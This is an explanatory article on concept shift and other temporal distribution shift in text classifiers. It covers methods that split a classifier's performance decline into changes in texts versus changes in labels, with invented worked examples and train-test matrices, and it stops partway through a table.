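# Concept shift in text classifiers over time, and what structured metadata can show about it

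## How a text classifier goes out of date

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to a category from a fixed list. Mail services use one to separate spam from ordinary messages, and a newspaper might use one to file articles under politics or sport. Developers build a classifier from documents that already have the correct category, or label, and then run it on unsorted documents. This works as long as the new documents resemble the old ones. After a few years they often do not, and the unchanged program makes more mistakes.

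Temporal shift is any difference between the data of two periods. People may write about new things or in a new way, or the proportions of the categories may change. The correct label for the same text may also change, because a word has changed its meaning or because the people who define the categories have redefined them. Only this last change is concept shift. It is the hardest to establish, since a rising error rate looks much the same whatever caused it.

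### Building and scoring a classifier

*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) describes a classifier as a function h that takes an object x and returns a predicted category h(x). Training searches many candidate functions for the one with the lowest average penalty for wrong answers on a set of labelled examples. With enough examples, a low error on them is good evidence of a low error on new cases, but the proof of this assumes that both come from the same probability distribution. It offers no guarantee for next year's documents if their distribution is different.

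Most developers now start a text classifier with a pretrained language model such as BERT, a neural network that has already learned general regularities of the language from a large body of unlabelled text. They then fine-tune the network, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) explains that this requires far less labelled data than training from scratch. Another option, which takes less computation, is to leave the pretrained network unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output. Either way, the pretraining text and the labelled examples have separate dates, and the classifier can go out of date because of either one.

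Developers score a classifier by comparing its answers with the known labels of documents it wasn't trained on. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is misleading when one category is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are spam and a filter flags 60 messages, 40 of which are spam. Its accuracy is 97%, but a filter that never flagged anything would reach 95%.

F1 shows how poorly the idle filter performs. It is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam (40 of 60 for the working filter), and recall, the share of spam that the filter flags (40 of 50). This average stays low if either value is low. The working filter has an F1 of 0.73, while the idle one has an F1 of 0 by convention.

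AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a classifier's scores rank examples, before they are turned into yes-or-no decisions. For a spam filter, it is the probability that a randomly chosen spam message gets a higher spam score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) used accuracy for a set of old school portraits, where the two labels are about equally common, and AUC for papers on arXiv, an online archive of scientific preprints, where the labels are unbalanced.

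### Three ways for the data to change

Write X for the text and Y for its label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of meeting a particular text together with a particular label. It splits into two factors in either of two equivalent ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y|X) P(X) = P(X|Y) P(Y)

The joint distribution of texts and labels, P(X, Y), can be factored as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first, P(X) describes which texts appear, and P(Y|X) is how likely each label is for a given text. In the second, P(Y) is how often each label occurs, and P(X|Y) describes the texts that have a given label. Types of shift are defined by which factor changes and which stays the same.

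In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input). González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, give the example of a program that monitors opinions about a politician on Twitter. In 2017 Twitter raised the maximum length of a tweet from 140 to 280 characters. Longer tweets appeared, but the extra length did not make a comment more likely to be positive. This change would not have made a perfect classifier less accurate, but it may do so to a real one, which has learned P(Y|X) only approximately and approximates it worst for kinds of text that were scarce in its training data.

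In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, a spam campaign might raise spam from 50 to 500 of every 1,000 messages without changing what spam or ordinary mail looks like. The filter described above still catches 80% of the spam and wrongly flags about 2% of the ordinary mail, so its AUC stays the same. But its accuracy falls from 97% to 89%, and its F1 rises from 0.73 to 0.88. Because the same shift can look like a decline, an improvement or no change depending on the measure, comparing scores across years means little without the frequency of each category.

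Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X), the probability of a label given the text. *Concept Drift Adaptation in Text Stream Mining Settings* (Garcia, Abilio and colleagues, 2024) uses "awful" to illustrate how words change meaning. In the 1850s, the words used most similarly to it included "majestic" and "solemn", but by the 1900s they were "terrible" and "horrible". A classifier trained on the earlier writing to detect praise would label "an awful cathedral" as praise, and readers of the later period would disagree.

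A classifier can also go out of date when the definitions of its categories change, even if the language does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) mentions job titles and the diagnostic criteria for mental illness as examples. Kouw and Loog describe a medical example with the classes "remission" and "complications", in which "complications" later came to include conditions it had not covered before.

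### A phrase that changed fields

Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as these. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) present *Wild-Time*, a collection of dated data sets for testing models on later data. One task is to predict a paper's primary arXiv category from its title, with 172 categories and papers from 2007 to 2022. They report that "neural network attack" was at first a popular keyword among security researchers and gradually became more common in machine learning. Two of their sample titles fit this pattern. "The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Setting", from the training years, is filed under cryptography and security, while "Progressive-Scale Boundary Blackbox Attack via Projective Gradient Estimation", from the test years, is filed under machine learning. Their standard model's in-period accuracy, meaning its accuracy on held-out titles from the same years as its training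 data, was 53.8%. Its accuracy on titles from later years was 45.9%.

Concept shift alone may not explain the history of this phrase. The table illustrates why with invented numbers, and each row describes 1,000 papers.

| | Security papers | Machine-learning papers | Security titles with the phrase | Machine-learning titles with the phrase | Chance that a title with the phrase is a security paper |
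|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 500 | 500 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Later period, only the mix of papers differs | 100 | 900 | 10 | 18 | 36% |
| Later period, only the usage differs | 500 | 500 | 10 | 50 | 17% |

The middle row shows pure label shift. The phrase still appears in 10% of security titles and 2% of machine-learning titles, as in the early period, but machine learning now makes up a larger share of all titles. For titles containing the phrase, P(Y|X) for security has therefore fallen from 83% to 36%, and the best guess has changed from security to machine learning. Lemberger and Panico's general rule is to multiply each label's old probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale so that the results add up to 1. This gives about 0.17 for security (0.83 × 0.2) and about 0.30 for machine learning (0.17 × 1.8), and 0.17 is 36% of the total.

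In the bottom row, the mix of papers is the same as at the start and the phrase still occurs in 60 titles, but who uses it has changed. This is concept shift even on the strictest definition.

A classifier trained on titles from the early period would assign every title with the phrase to security, and in both later periods it would be wrong more often than right. For the middle row, it is enough to know or estimate the new category frequencies and apply the rule above. For the bottom row, somebody has to label new documents because, as Kouw and Loog explain, estimating P(Y|X) requires texts and labels observed together.

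Label shift does not always change P(Y|X). If the phrase occurred only in security titles, the growth of machine learning would make titles with the phrase rarer, but their label would still be certain. This would also count as covariate shift, because P(X) would change and P(Y|X) would not. Both González and colleagues and *Dive into Deep Learning* point out that the two kinds of shift can overlap.

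The fall in accuracy on arXiv from 53.8% to 45.9% does not show which kind of shift caused it. Holzinger and Colletti say that both the mix of categories and the terminology shifted there, and that the kinds of shift rarely occur alone. In their version of the task, which used seven categories and included abstracts as well as titles, most models lost only about 3 points of AUC on later years. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that pretraining had already covered the relevant vocabulary. That is plausible, but the choice of measure may also explain some of the difference between the two results, since AUC is much less sensitive than accuracy to a changing mix of categories.

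### What different authors mean by the terms

Writers agree more about the formulas than about the names. González and colleagues list seven other names for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change. These synonyms are harmless, but the disagreement about concept shift is substantive.

Kouw and Loog, Lemberger and Panico, and the thesis *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) all require P(X) to stay fixed under concept shift. This makes it the reverse of covariate shift, but in a real archive the texts nearly always change as well. González and colleagues accept that P(X) may change along with the concept, as when a virus mutates and the same disease produces new symptoms. They still hold P(X) fixed in their experiments, because otherwise none of the four distributions would stay constant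 and the problem would be essentially unlearnable. That is a good reason to design an experiment this way, but not to expect the same of real data. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) uses the term more broadly, for a change in any conditional distribution, including P(X|Y), while noting that it originally referred to a changing context that alters the target concepts.

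"Concept drift" is also used inconsistently. Lemberger and Panico use it for concept shift that depends on time, and Holzinger and Colletti likewise restrict it to changes in P(Y|X). Garcia and colleagues, who review work on continuous streams of text, apply it to any change in P(X,Y). They call a change in P(Y|X) "real" drift and a change in P(X) alone "virtual" drift. A paper may therefore report concept drift when the only change is new vocabulary.

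Label shift has no settled meaning either. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction, defines it as a change in the label distribution, P(Y), while the distribution of texts, P(X), stays the same. But a label's overall frequency is the sum of P(Y|X) times P(X) over all texts. If P(Y) changes while P(X) is fixed, P(Y|X) must also have changed, and most of the authors above would call that concept shift.

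Here, concept shift means a change in P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) also changes. Concept drift means concept shift that happens over time. Label shift still requires P(X|Y) to stay the same. When new category frequencies explain the whole change in P(Y|X), as in the middle row of the table, label shift is the more exact term and is used instead of concept shift.

### Pace, dates and other metadata

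Change can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Twitter's new length limit was a sudden change, as is a new definition that takes effect on a fixed day. The meaning of "awful" changed gradually, over decades, though Garcia and colleagues cite work that found word meanings shifting within weeks or even hours. Some authors divide gradual change into cases where the data pass through intermediate stages and cases where they alternate between the old pattern and the new one until the new one prevails. Recurring change goes away and comes back, like demand for Santa hats. In an example from *Dive into Deep Learning*, a shop's recommendation system keeps suggesting the hats long after Christmas.

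A researcher can compare the periods before and after a sudden change, but a gradual change has no clear break. Neighbouring periods then differ only a little, though, so a model that receives fresh labels at each step has some chance of keeping up. Yao and colleagues deliberately chose data sets with gradual change, so their results are a poor guide to what happens when a rule changes suddenly.

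Studying any of this requires structured metadata, the fields recorded about a document separately from its text, such as its filing date, subject code or examiner. The date is the most widely available field but the least specific. If a classifier's scores fall from one year's test documents to the next, new wording, a new mix of categories or new labelling standards could each be the cause. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift*, a set of teaching notes, accordingly treats "temporal" as a property largely independent of the division into covariate, label and concept shift. A subject code narrows the possible causes because it lets researchers compare documents from one field across the years, excluding the effect of growth in other fields. Patent applications have both a date and a subject code, which is much of their appeal as a test case.

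## Separating changed texts from changed labels: the theory

A classifier's error rate is an average over documents, so it can rise for two reasons. The later period may contain more documents of the kinds on which the classifier always made more errors, or the classifier may now be wrong more often on documents of the same kind than it was before.

Take a fixed classifier and a text x. Write R₀(x) for the chance that the classifier's label for x is wrong in the early period, and R₁(x) for the same chance in the later period. If p(x) and q(x) are the frequencies of x in the two periods, and Σ means a sum over all texts, then

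early error = Σ p(x) R₀(x)

later error = Σ q(x) R₁(x)

The classifier gives x the same label in both periods, so R₀(x) and R₁(x) can differ only if P(Y|X) has changed for that text. A difference between p and q is a change in the texts. Either change can raise the total, but the two can also offset each other, so an archive with serious concept shift may show no rise.

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model predicts a number instead of a category. It predicts y as φ times x and is scored by squared error. In one version, y comes first and x is y plus random noise; in the other, x comes first and y is x plus random noise. When the average of whichever comes first moves from μ₁ to μ₂, which is label shift in the first version and covariate shift in the second, the average squared error rises by (1−φ)²(μ₂²−μ₁²) in both. With φ = 0.5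 and a move from 0 to 2, the rise is exactly 1.

### The three-term decomposition

The natural remedy is to change one thing at a time. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) does this with a method called distribution shift decomposition (DISDE). To isolate a change in P(Y|X), DISDE compares R₀ and R₁ over the same texts with the same weights. But R₀(x) is undefined for a text that never occurred in the early period, and R₁(x) is undefined for one that has since disappeared. The comparison therefore needs a shared distribution s(x), which gives more weight to texts common in both periods.

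With s in hand, the change in total error splits into three parts:

| Term | Formula | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Early mix | Σ s(x) R₀(x) − Σ p(x) R₀(x) | The texts go from the early mix to the shared one, at early error rates |
| Like-for-like | Σ s(x) R₁(x) − Σ s(x) R₀(x) | The error rates go from early to later, on the shared mix |
| Later mix | Σ q(x) R₁(x) − Σ s(x) R₁(x) | The texts go from the shared mix to the later one, at later error rates |

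Adding the rows cancels both averages over s and leaves the later error minus the early error, so the split is exact for any choice of s. Cai and colleagues call the two mix terms "X shift" and the like-for-like term "Y|X shift".

Each term points to a different repair. A large early mix term means that difficult cases already in the training data have become more common, and giving them more weight in training may be enough. A large later mix term means that the classifier is failing on cases that were rare or absent in training, so it needs new examples of them. A large like-for-like term means that the old labels are a poor guide to the new ones, so the classifier needs new labels or an extra input that explains the difference. The line between the two mix terms is partly arbitrary, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, and adding them together is sensible for many purposes.

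For the shared distribution they choose

s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

where ∝ means "proportional to": the values still have to be rescaled to add up to 1. If x is much more common in one period than in the other, the formula comes close to the smaller of the two frequencies, so a text gets a large weight only if it is common in both. Other choices would also work, such as the smaller of p(x) and q(x) itself. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions were not very sensitive to the choice. The advantage of their formula is that an ordinary classifier can estimate the weights.

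### Estimating the weights

Because s is a calculating device, nobody can draw documents from it, but reweighting real documents gives the same averages as drawing from s would. An early document has the weight s(x)/p(x), which is proportional to q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)). A later document has the weight s(x)/q(x), which is proportional to p(x)/(p(x)+q(x)).

If an analyst pools equal numbers of documents from the two periods, a document with text x has probability q(x)/(p(x)+q(x)) of coming from the later period, where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x in the early and later periods. The analyst estimates this probability as π(x) by training a second classifier to predict a document's period instead of its category. Early documents get the weight π(x) and later ones get 1−π(x). An early document whose text is equally likely in either period (π = 0.5) therefore counts ten times as much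 as one that is clearly early (π = 0.05).

The analyst scores the original classifier on held-out documents from both periods, computes the weighted error rate in each, and takes the differences. If the later period's share α of the pooled documents is not one half, the analyst must also divide both weights by (1−α)π(x) + α(1−π(x)). The analyst needs enough labelled documents from the later period to evaluate the classifier, but not enough to train a new one. Repeating the calculation on random resamples of the data gives a margin of error.

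Cai and colleagues tested the method on 2018 US census data, using two states in place of two periods. A model trained to predict employment in West Virginia was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. They had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and tends to be higher in Maryland. The early mix term accounted for 0.8 points of the drop in accuracy, the like-for-like term for 6.3 (standard error about 1) and the later mix term for 1.4. In another test, they trained the model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. The later mix term was then 17.2 points and the like-for-like term was almost zero. The method identified the planted cause in both tests, but both used tables of census answers rather than text.

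### A worked example with two fields

The derivation also works when x is not a text. Cai and colleagues replace x with any other variable Z, including metadata that the classifier is not given. R₀(z) and R₁(z) are then the average error rates among documents with the value z, such as a subject code. If the list of codes is short, counting documents gives p(z) and q(z) directly, so no period classifier is needed.

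In this invented example, the documents belong to two fields.

| | Early share | Later share | Shared distribution | Early error | Later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field A | 60% | 40% | 50% | 30% | 32% |
| Field B | 40% | 60% | 50% | 40% | 48% |
| All documents | 100% | 100% | 100% | 34.0% | 41.6% |

The total error rises by 7.6 points, from 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 40 = 34.0% in the early period to 0.4 × 32 + 0.6 × 48 = 41.6% in the later one. The formula for s gives 0.6 × 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.24 for field A and the same for field B, so each field has half the weight after rescaling. On this 50/50 mix, the early error would have been 35.0% and the later error 40.0%.

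The early mix term is therefore 35.0 − 34.0 = 1.0 point, the like-for-like term is 40.0 − 35.0 = 5.0 points, and the later mix term is 41.6 − 40.0 = 1.6 points. Growth in the harder field explains 2.6 of the 7.6 points, and the other 5.0 arose within the fields.

It would be a mistake to report those 5.0 points as concept shift. When Z is a field, R(z) is an average over all the texts in that field, and it can rise because the texts have changed. Suppose that the documents in field B come in two kinds, those with vocabulary familiar from the training data and those without. Its rise from 40% to 48% could come about in either of these ways:

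| Field B | Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Error on familiar texts | Error on unfamiliar texts | Error in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 70% | 30% | 34% | 54% | 40% |
| Later, only the texts differ | 30% | 70% | 34% | 54% | 48% |
| Later, only the labels differ | 70% | 30% | 42% | 62% | 48% |

The field codes alone give the same figures in both cases. An analyst can tell the cases apart by repeating the decomposition within each field, using features of the text. In the middle row, the shared distribution is half familiar and half unfamiliar texts. The error on it is 44% in both periods, so the like-for-like term is zero and all 8 points come from changed texts. In the bottom row, all 8 points come from the like-for-like term.

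If the texts in field A did not change, its rise of 2 points remains like-for-like, meaning it comes from changed errors on comparable texts. Each field has half the weight, so in the middle row the 5.0 points divide into 4.0 for changed texts and 1.0 for the like-for-like part. In the bottom row, all 5.0 points are like-for-like. Real texts don't fall into two distinct kinds, so the analyst would use an embedding, a list of numbers produced by a language model to represent a text, and train a separate period classifier within each field.

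Two checks are still needed. The first is for label shift, which can itself change P(Y|X). This check uses the label Y as Z, so R(y) is the error rate among documents of one category. Label shift leaves that rate unchanged, so the like-for-like term is zero. The spam filter described earlier would show this pattern, since only the amount of spam changed.

The other check is for label changes that cancel out. A new definition might bring some borderline documents into a category and remove others. The classifier's old answers would then become wrong for some texts and right for others, and its average accuracy could stay the same. A like-for-like term near zero is therefore weak evidence that the labels are stable, unless it is also near zero within smaller groups.

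### Cases that exist in only one period

Overlap is the condition that the cases being compared occur in both periods. We can extend the worked example with a field C that did not exist in the early period. C makes up 10% of the later documents, A and B shrink in proportion, and the classifier is wrong on 70% of the documents in C. The total rise is now 10.4 points. Because s gives C no weight, the like-for-like term stays at 5.0, while the later mix term grows from 1.6 to 4.4. This is reasonable because C has no earlier error rate to compare with. However, the like-for-like term describes only the part of the archive that the two periods have in common, which may be small, and the decomposition is invalid if there is no overlap.

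Text makes this problem much worse. Hardly any long document appears word for word in two periods, and a good period classifier can date most documents from product names or fashionable terms. Suppose the period classifier gives 990 of 1,000 early documents a π of 0.01 and the other ten a π of 0.9. Those ten would carry nearly half of the total weight, and the result would depend on whether the classifier happened to label them correctly. *MANDOLINE* (Chen, 2021) names non-overlapping data and high-dimensional data as conditions under which importance weighting, the general name for this kind of reweighting, works poorly. Text is high-dimensional because it has a great many features.

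Using fewer features restores the overlap, but documents with the same features can still have different texts, and any change in those differences is counted in the like-for-like term. Cai and colleagues give an example in which networks identified land use from satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards. Decomposing on the internal features of a network trained in the standard way gave mix terms of 2.8 and 4.6 points and a like-for-like term of almost exactly zero. They then tried DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that look alike in both periods. The mix terms shrank to 0.3 and 1.5 points, but the like-for-like term rose to 5.3.

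The images and their correct labels were the same for both networks. The networks made different mistakes, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the features. Still, more than 5 points of "Y|X shift" appeared when the features changed, and it would be hard to attribute this to the meaning of the land-use categories. An estimate for text should therefore come with results for several sets of features.

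A smaller restriction is that DISDE does not directly apply to F1, though it works for accuracy and other scores that are averages over individual cases.

### The order of the terms

In the worked example, field B grew and also had the larger rise in errors. Part of the overall increase in errors occurred only because both changes happened, and no fact about the archive determines which change it should be attributed to. So analyses can also disagree about the cause, whatever the quality of the data.

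The next table splits the same 7.6 points in three ways for the case in which the texts changed only in field B and the labels changed only in field A.

| Method | Mix of fields | Texts within fields | Errors on comparable texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared distribution | 2.6 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Change the fields, then the texts, then the labels | 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| Change the labels, then the texts, then the fields | 3.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 |

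The arithmetic is correct in every row. The part that might be concept shift stays close to 1 point in all of them, so the choice of method hardly matters for the main question here. It does matter for the other two columns, where texts are the main cause in the first two rows but only tie with the mix of fields in the last.

A common solution is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint gain among players. It averages each cause's contribution over every possible order. In this example, averaging over all six orders again gives 2.6, 4.0 and 1.0. These values match those from the shared distribution only because a 50/50 mix happens to lie midway between the early and later mixes. Averaging removes the arbitrary choice of an order, but it doesn't make the resulting split a fact about the archive.

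### Attribution with a causal graph

Zhang and colleagues use Shapley values to divide a model's decline in performance among changes in separate causal mechanisms. Their method starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. The graph breaks the joint distribution into mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes. For every combination of mechanisms, the method estimates how the model would have scored if only those had changed. Because a mechanism's contribution depends on the order of the changes, its share of the decline is its average contribution over all orders. The number of combinations doubles with every added mechanism, so the method needs approximations when there are many. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) takes the same approach for the same reason.

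In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care from hospital records in the US Midwest and tested it on 250 patients in the South. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The score was 0.0366 worse in the South, and the method attributed 0.0108 of that, or 29.5%, to patients' ages. The researchers had removed some older patients from the training data to create the difference, so age was a known cause. Adding older patients back reduced the gap between the regions by 36.6%. Their experiments used tables and images, but no text.

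The method assumes that the graph is known and includes every relevant variable. For documents, even the direction of the arrow between text and label is debatable. A librarian reads a book before giving it a subject code, so the label comes from the text, whereas a spammer decides to send spam before writing the message, so the text comes from the label. As the example with φ showed, the same decline in performance has a different cause in each case, and data from the two periods cannot in general determine the direction of the arrow. If the graph is wrong, the method still produces numbers that add up, but it may divide the effect of a single cause among several mechanisms.

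### Two hierarchical methods

*A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) requires much less causal knowledge. The analyst only has to divide the inputs into baseline variables W and the remaining variables Z. The method splits the distribution into P(W), P(Z|W) and P(Y|W,Z), and replaces the old version of each with the new one in that order. If W is the subject code and Z is the text, these three factors are the columns of the last table, and the method gives the row that changes the fields first. It then divides the shares for Z and Y among individual variables, with confidence intervals.

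Feng and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted whether hospital patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for patients in general and 53% for those with heart failure. Most of the decline came from differences in the patients, especially in two groups of diagnoses related to drugs, substance use and mental health. In a second study, a model of public health insurance coverage fell from 84% accuracy in Nebraska to 66% in Louisiana, mainly because of a change in P(Y|W,Z), to which income contributed most. Both studies used tabular data. For text, Feng and colleagues suggest using embeddings or a small number of interpretable concepts, and say that analysing text directly needs more work. Their method also requires overlap, and has no shared distribution to use where overlap is missing.

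An average can hide a severe decline in one group. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, search for such groups with a framework called SHIFT. The analyst sets a minimum group size and the smallest decline worth knowing about. SHIFT uses part of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and the rest to test whether its decline is real, so that a chance fluctuation isn't reported as a discovery. It tests separately for declines due to changes in the inputs and declines due to changes in P(Y|X). If either test finds a decline, further tests check whether a change in only a few variables would explain it.

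Singh and colleagues studied the insurance question again, using new samples from the same two states. Accuracy fell by 13.7 points on average, but by 19.4 points in a group that made up 50.6% of the Louisiana data. Demographic variables could explain the decline. When they updated the model only for that group and those variables, its overall AUC rose from 0.692 to 0.748, compared with 0.730 after retraining for everyone on all the variables.

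The insurance result also shows why the check for label shift matters. In these samples, 19.9% of people in Nebraska and 40.4% in Louisiana had public insurance. Label shift on that scale could change P(Y|X) by itself. The two studies report a change in P(Y|X), but neither measures how much of it the different base rates would produce.

SHIFT is the only one of these methods that its developers also tried on text. The classifier, a small variant of BERT, had to identify toxic online comments. Its accuracy was 1.3 points lower on comments that mentioned women than on the rest. Using 768-dimensional embeddings, Singh and colleagues found a group of at least 5% of the comments in which a difference in the texts had lowered accuracy by more than 5 points. The test for a change in P(Y|X) did not detect one (p = 0.83).

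That is encouraging for using these methods on documents, but the study compared two groups of comments, not two periods. The negative result also calls for caution, because in simulations where Singh and colleagues planted a change in a small group, their test detected a change in the inputs in 94% of trials and a change in P(Y|X) in only 56%.

*ShapShift* (2026) also extends DISDE, using a learned decision tree to find the regions of the data with large concept shift. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) applies the decomposition to panels of consumers simulated by language models. If the like-for-like term dominates, matching the panel's demographics to the real population will not correct its answers.

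### Causes that nobody recorded

The most important warning for work on archives comes from Cai and colleagues' census test, where much of the apparent change in the rule came from a population difference that the data did not record. The like-for-like term of 6.3 points looked like a change in how employment depends on a person's characteristics. But when Cai and colleagues added education to the inputs and retrained the model on West Virginia alone, its accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%.

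The general argument takes one line. Let U be a factor that affects the label but is missing from the data. Then

P(Y|X) = Σ P(Y|X,u) P(u|X)

where the sum runs over the possible values u. P(Y|X) changes whenever the mix of values P(u|X) changes, even if P(Y|X,U) stays exactly as it was.

In a hypothetical office that approves or rejects applications, strict reviewers approve 40% of applications with a particular kind of text, and lenient reviewers approve 80%. If each group handles half of these applications, the approval rate is 60%. If strict reviewers later handle three quarters of them, it falls to 50%. P(Y|X) has then changed for a classifier that uses only the text, even though no reviewer has changed their standards. A general tightening of standards could produce the same fall.

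Under the definition used here, this is concept shift if X is the text alone, but covariate shift if X also includes the reviewer's identity. The diagnosis therefore depends on what the archive recorded. If the files name the reviewer, the analyst can use that field as Z and check whether approval rates changed for individual reviewers. Some causes are harder to capture. For example, patent examiners compare each application with a growing body of earlier publications, which neither the text nor the subject code describes.

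Faults in the records can have the same effect. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. When the software fails to match some users to their listening history, it records their activity as zero. These users are no more likely to leave than before, so the share who leave among people with zero recorded activity drops. P(Y|X) has changed when X is the recorded activity, but not when X is the real activity.

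Leest and colleagues tested a method that estimates the model's current F1 by reweighting old labelled cases, on the assumption that P(Y|X) is stable. When users really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that F1 had not changed. When the recording fault only made users look less active, the estimate was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. A document archive could have a similar fault if, for example, an export program began to cut off long texts.

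Singh and colleagues found a real fault of this kind with SHIFT. They moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that treats patients regardless of their ability to pay. The tests flagged the number of emergency visits, which were counted differently in the two hospitals' data. After a correction, the test no longer found a significant decline due to the inputs. The method narrowed the search to one variable, but people had to examine the data extraction to find out what was wrong with it.

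Another approach is to estimate how much the causes that remain unrecorded could matter. The framework in *omitted variable bias in language models under distribution shift* (2026) converts an assumed strength for the omitted variables into bounds on a language model's worst-case performance. The result is a range whose width depends on that assumption.

Recording more metadata helps, but it also makes the overlap condition harder to meet. Each added field divides the archive into smaller groups, and more of those groups will exist in only one period. Two subject areas and 50 reviewers make 100 combinations, many of them with few documents. If no reviewer worked in both periods, we cannot compare the same reviewer's labels across periods, so we cannot tell whether the standards became stricter or the later reviewers were simply stricter.

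## Experiments that train on one period and test on another

Most of the evidence on ageing classifiers comes from simpler experiments than the decompositions above. Researchers divide dated, labelled documents into periods, train a separate model on each period and score every model on every period. The scores form a train-test matrix, with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The diagonal holds the in-period scores, for which the training and test periods are the same.

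Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, built these matrices for eight tasks. In one of them, a model reads a single tweet by a US politician and predicts the author's party. These are the corners of that matrix, in F1 points averaged over the two parties:

| | Tested on 2015 | Tested on 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on 2015 | 91.4 | 48.4 |
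| Trained on 2020 | 45.8 | 78.0 |

The top row shows deterioration, the fall in one fixed model's score as the test data get later. The 2015 model scores 43.0 points lower on tweets from 2020 than on tweets from its own year. The right-hand column shows the adaptation gain, the improvement on a given test period from training on more recent data. On the same 2020 tweets, the 2020 model scores 29.6 points higher than the 2015 model. The deterioration is 13.4 points larger than the adaptation gain because the 2015 model scores 13.4 points higher on its own year than the 2020 model does on its own.

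### What each reading mixes in

Write S(i, j) for the score of a model trained on period i and tested on period j. As a rough approximation, suppose that

S(i, j) = a(i) + b(j) − c(i, j)

where a(i) is the quality of the training set, b(j) is how easy the test set is, and c(i, j) is the cost of the mismatch between the periods, which is zero when i = j. Then

deterioration = S(i, i) − S(i, j) = c(i, j) + b(i) − b(j)

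adaptation gain = S(j, j) − S(i, j) = c(i, j) + a(j) − a(i)

Deterioration therefore includes any change in the difficulty of the test documents. If later documents are easier, a fixed model can score higher on them than on earlier ones, even though the mismatch between training and test periods reduces its accuracy. The adaptation gain compares models on the same test set, so difficulty cancels out, but any difference in quality between the training sets remains. Researchers can remove part of that difference by making the training sets equal in size, but they have no similar way to control the difficulty of the test documents.

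If the mismatch costs the same in both directions, an average over all four cells removes both distortions:

c(i, j) = ½ [S(i, i) + S(j, j) − S(i, j) − S(j, i)]

For the politicians' tweets, this gives 37.6 points. The calculation requires the new model's score on the old tweets, a score that nobody running a classifier would normally collect.

Luu and colleagues fixed the test period and varied the training period so that differences in difficulty between test periods would not affect the comparison. Agarwal and Nenkova (2021), in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, object that a single test period cannot show whether a model in use gets worse. A fixed test period suits someone deciding whether to pay for new labels, who needs to know the adaptation gain, but someone who has to guarantee a level of accuracy next year needs to measure deterioration across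 several test periods.

### Summary scores

A matrix with six periods has 36 cells, so both teams reduce theirs to a few numbers. Luu and colleagues use a temporal degradation (TD) score. For a fixed test period t, they compare the model trained on each period t′ with the in-period model:

D(t′) = S(t′, t) − S(t, t) if t′ is earlier than t

D(t′) = S(t, t) − S(t′, t) if t′ is later than t

If accuracy falls with distance in time, D is negative for the earlier training periods and positive for the later ones. The slope of the best-fitting line through these values is the TD score for that test period, and the average over test periods is the TD score for the task. A score of 5 means that accuracy drops by about 5 points for each year between the training and test data. Despite its name, TD is the same kind of measure as the adaptation gain, because both compare different models on the same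 test set.

The change of sign in the score can make a sudden loss look gradual. Suppose a model loses 6 points whenever the training and test years differ, however far apart they are. With five years of training data and the middle year as the test set, D is −6, −6, 0, 6 and 6, and the slope is 3.6 points a year. The formula also takes the absolute value of each slope, so random positive and negative slopes cannot cancel out, and a task with no temporal shift would still get a TD slightly above zero.

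Agarwal and Nenkova measure deterioration and adaptation separately. To compute the deterioration score, they subtract each fixed model's score on the first period after training from its score on each later period, then average the differences. A negative value means that models got worse. To compute the adaptation score, they subtract the oldest model's score on each test period from each more recent model's score on the same period, and average again. A positive value means that newer training data helped. They also compute versions that compare only neighbouring periods.

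One of their matrices shows how much the choice of reading can matter. It contains F1 scores for RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT, on named entity recognition (marking the names of people, places and organisations) in tweets.

| Training year | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 67.5 | 69.4 | 68.3 | 67.8 | 77.8 |
| 2015 | | 72.0 | 70.5 | 68.3 | 78.3 |
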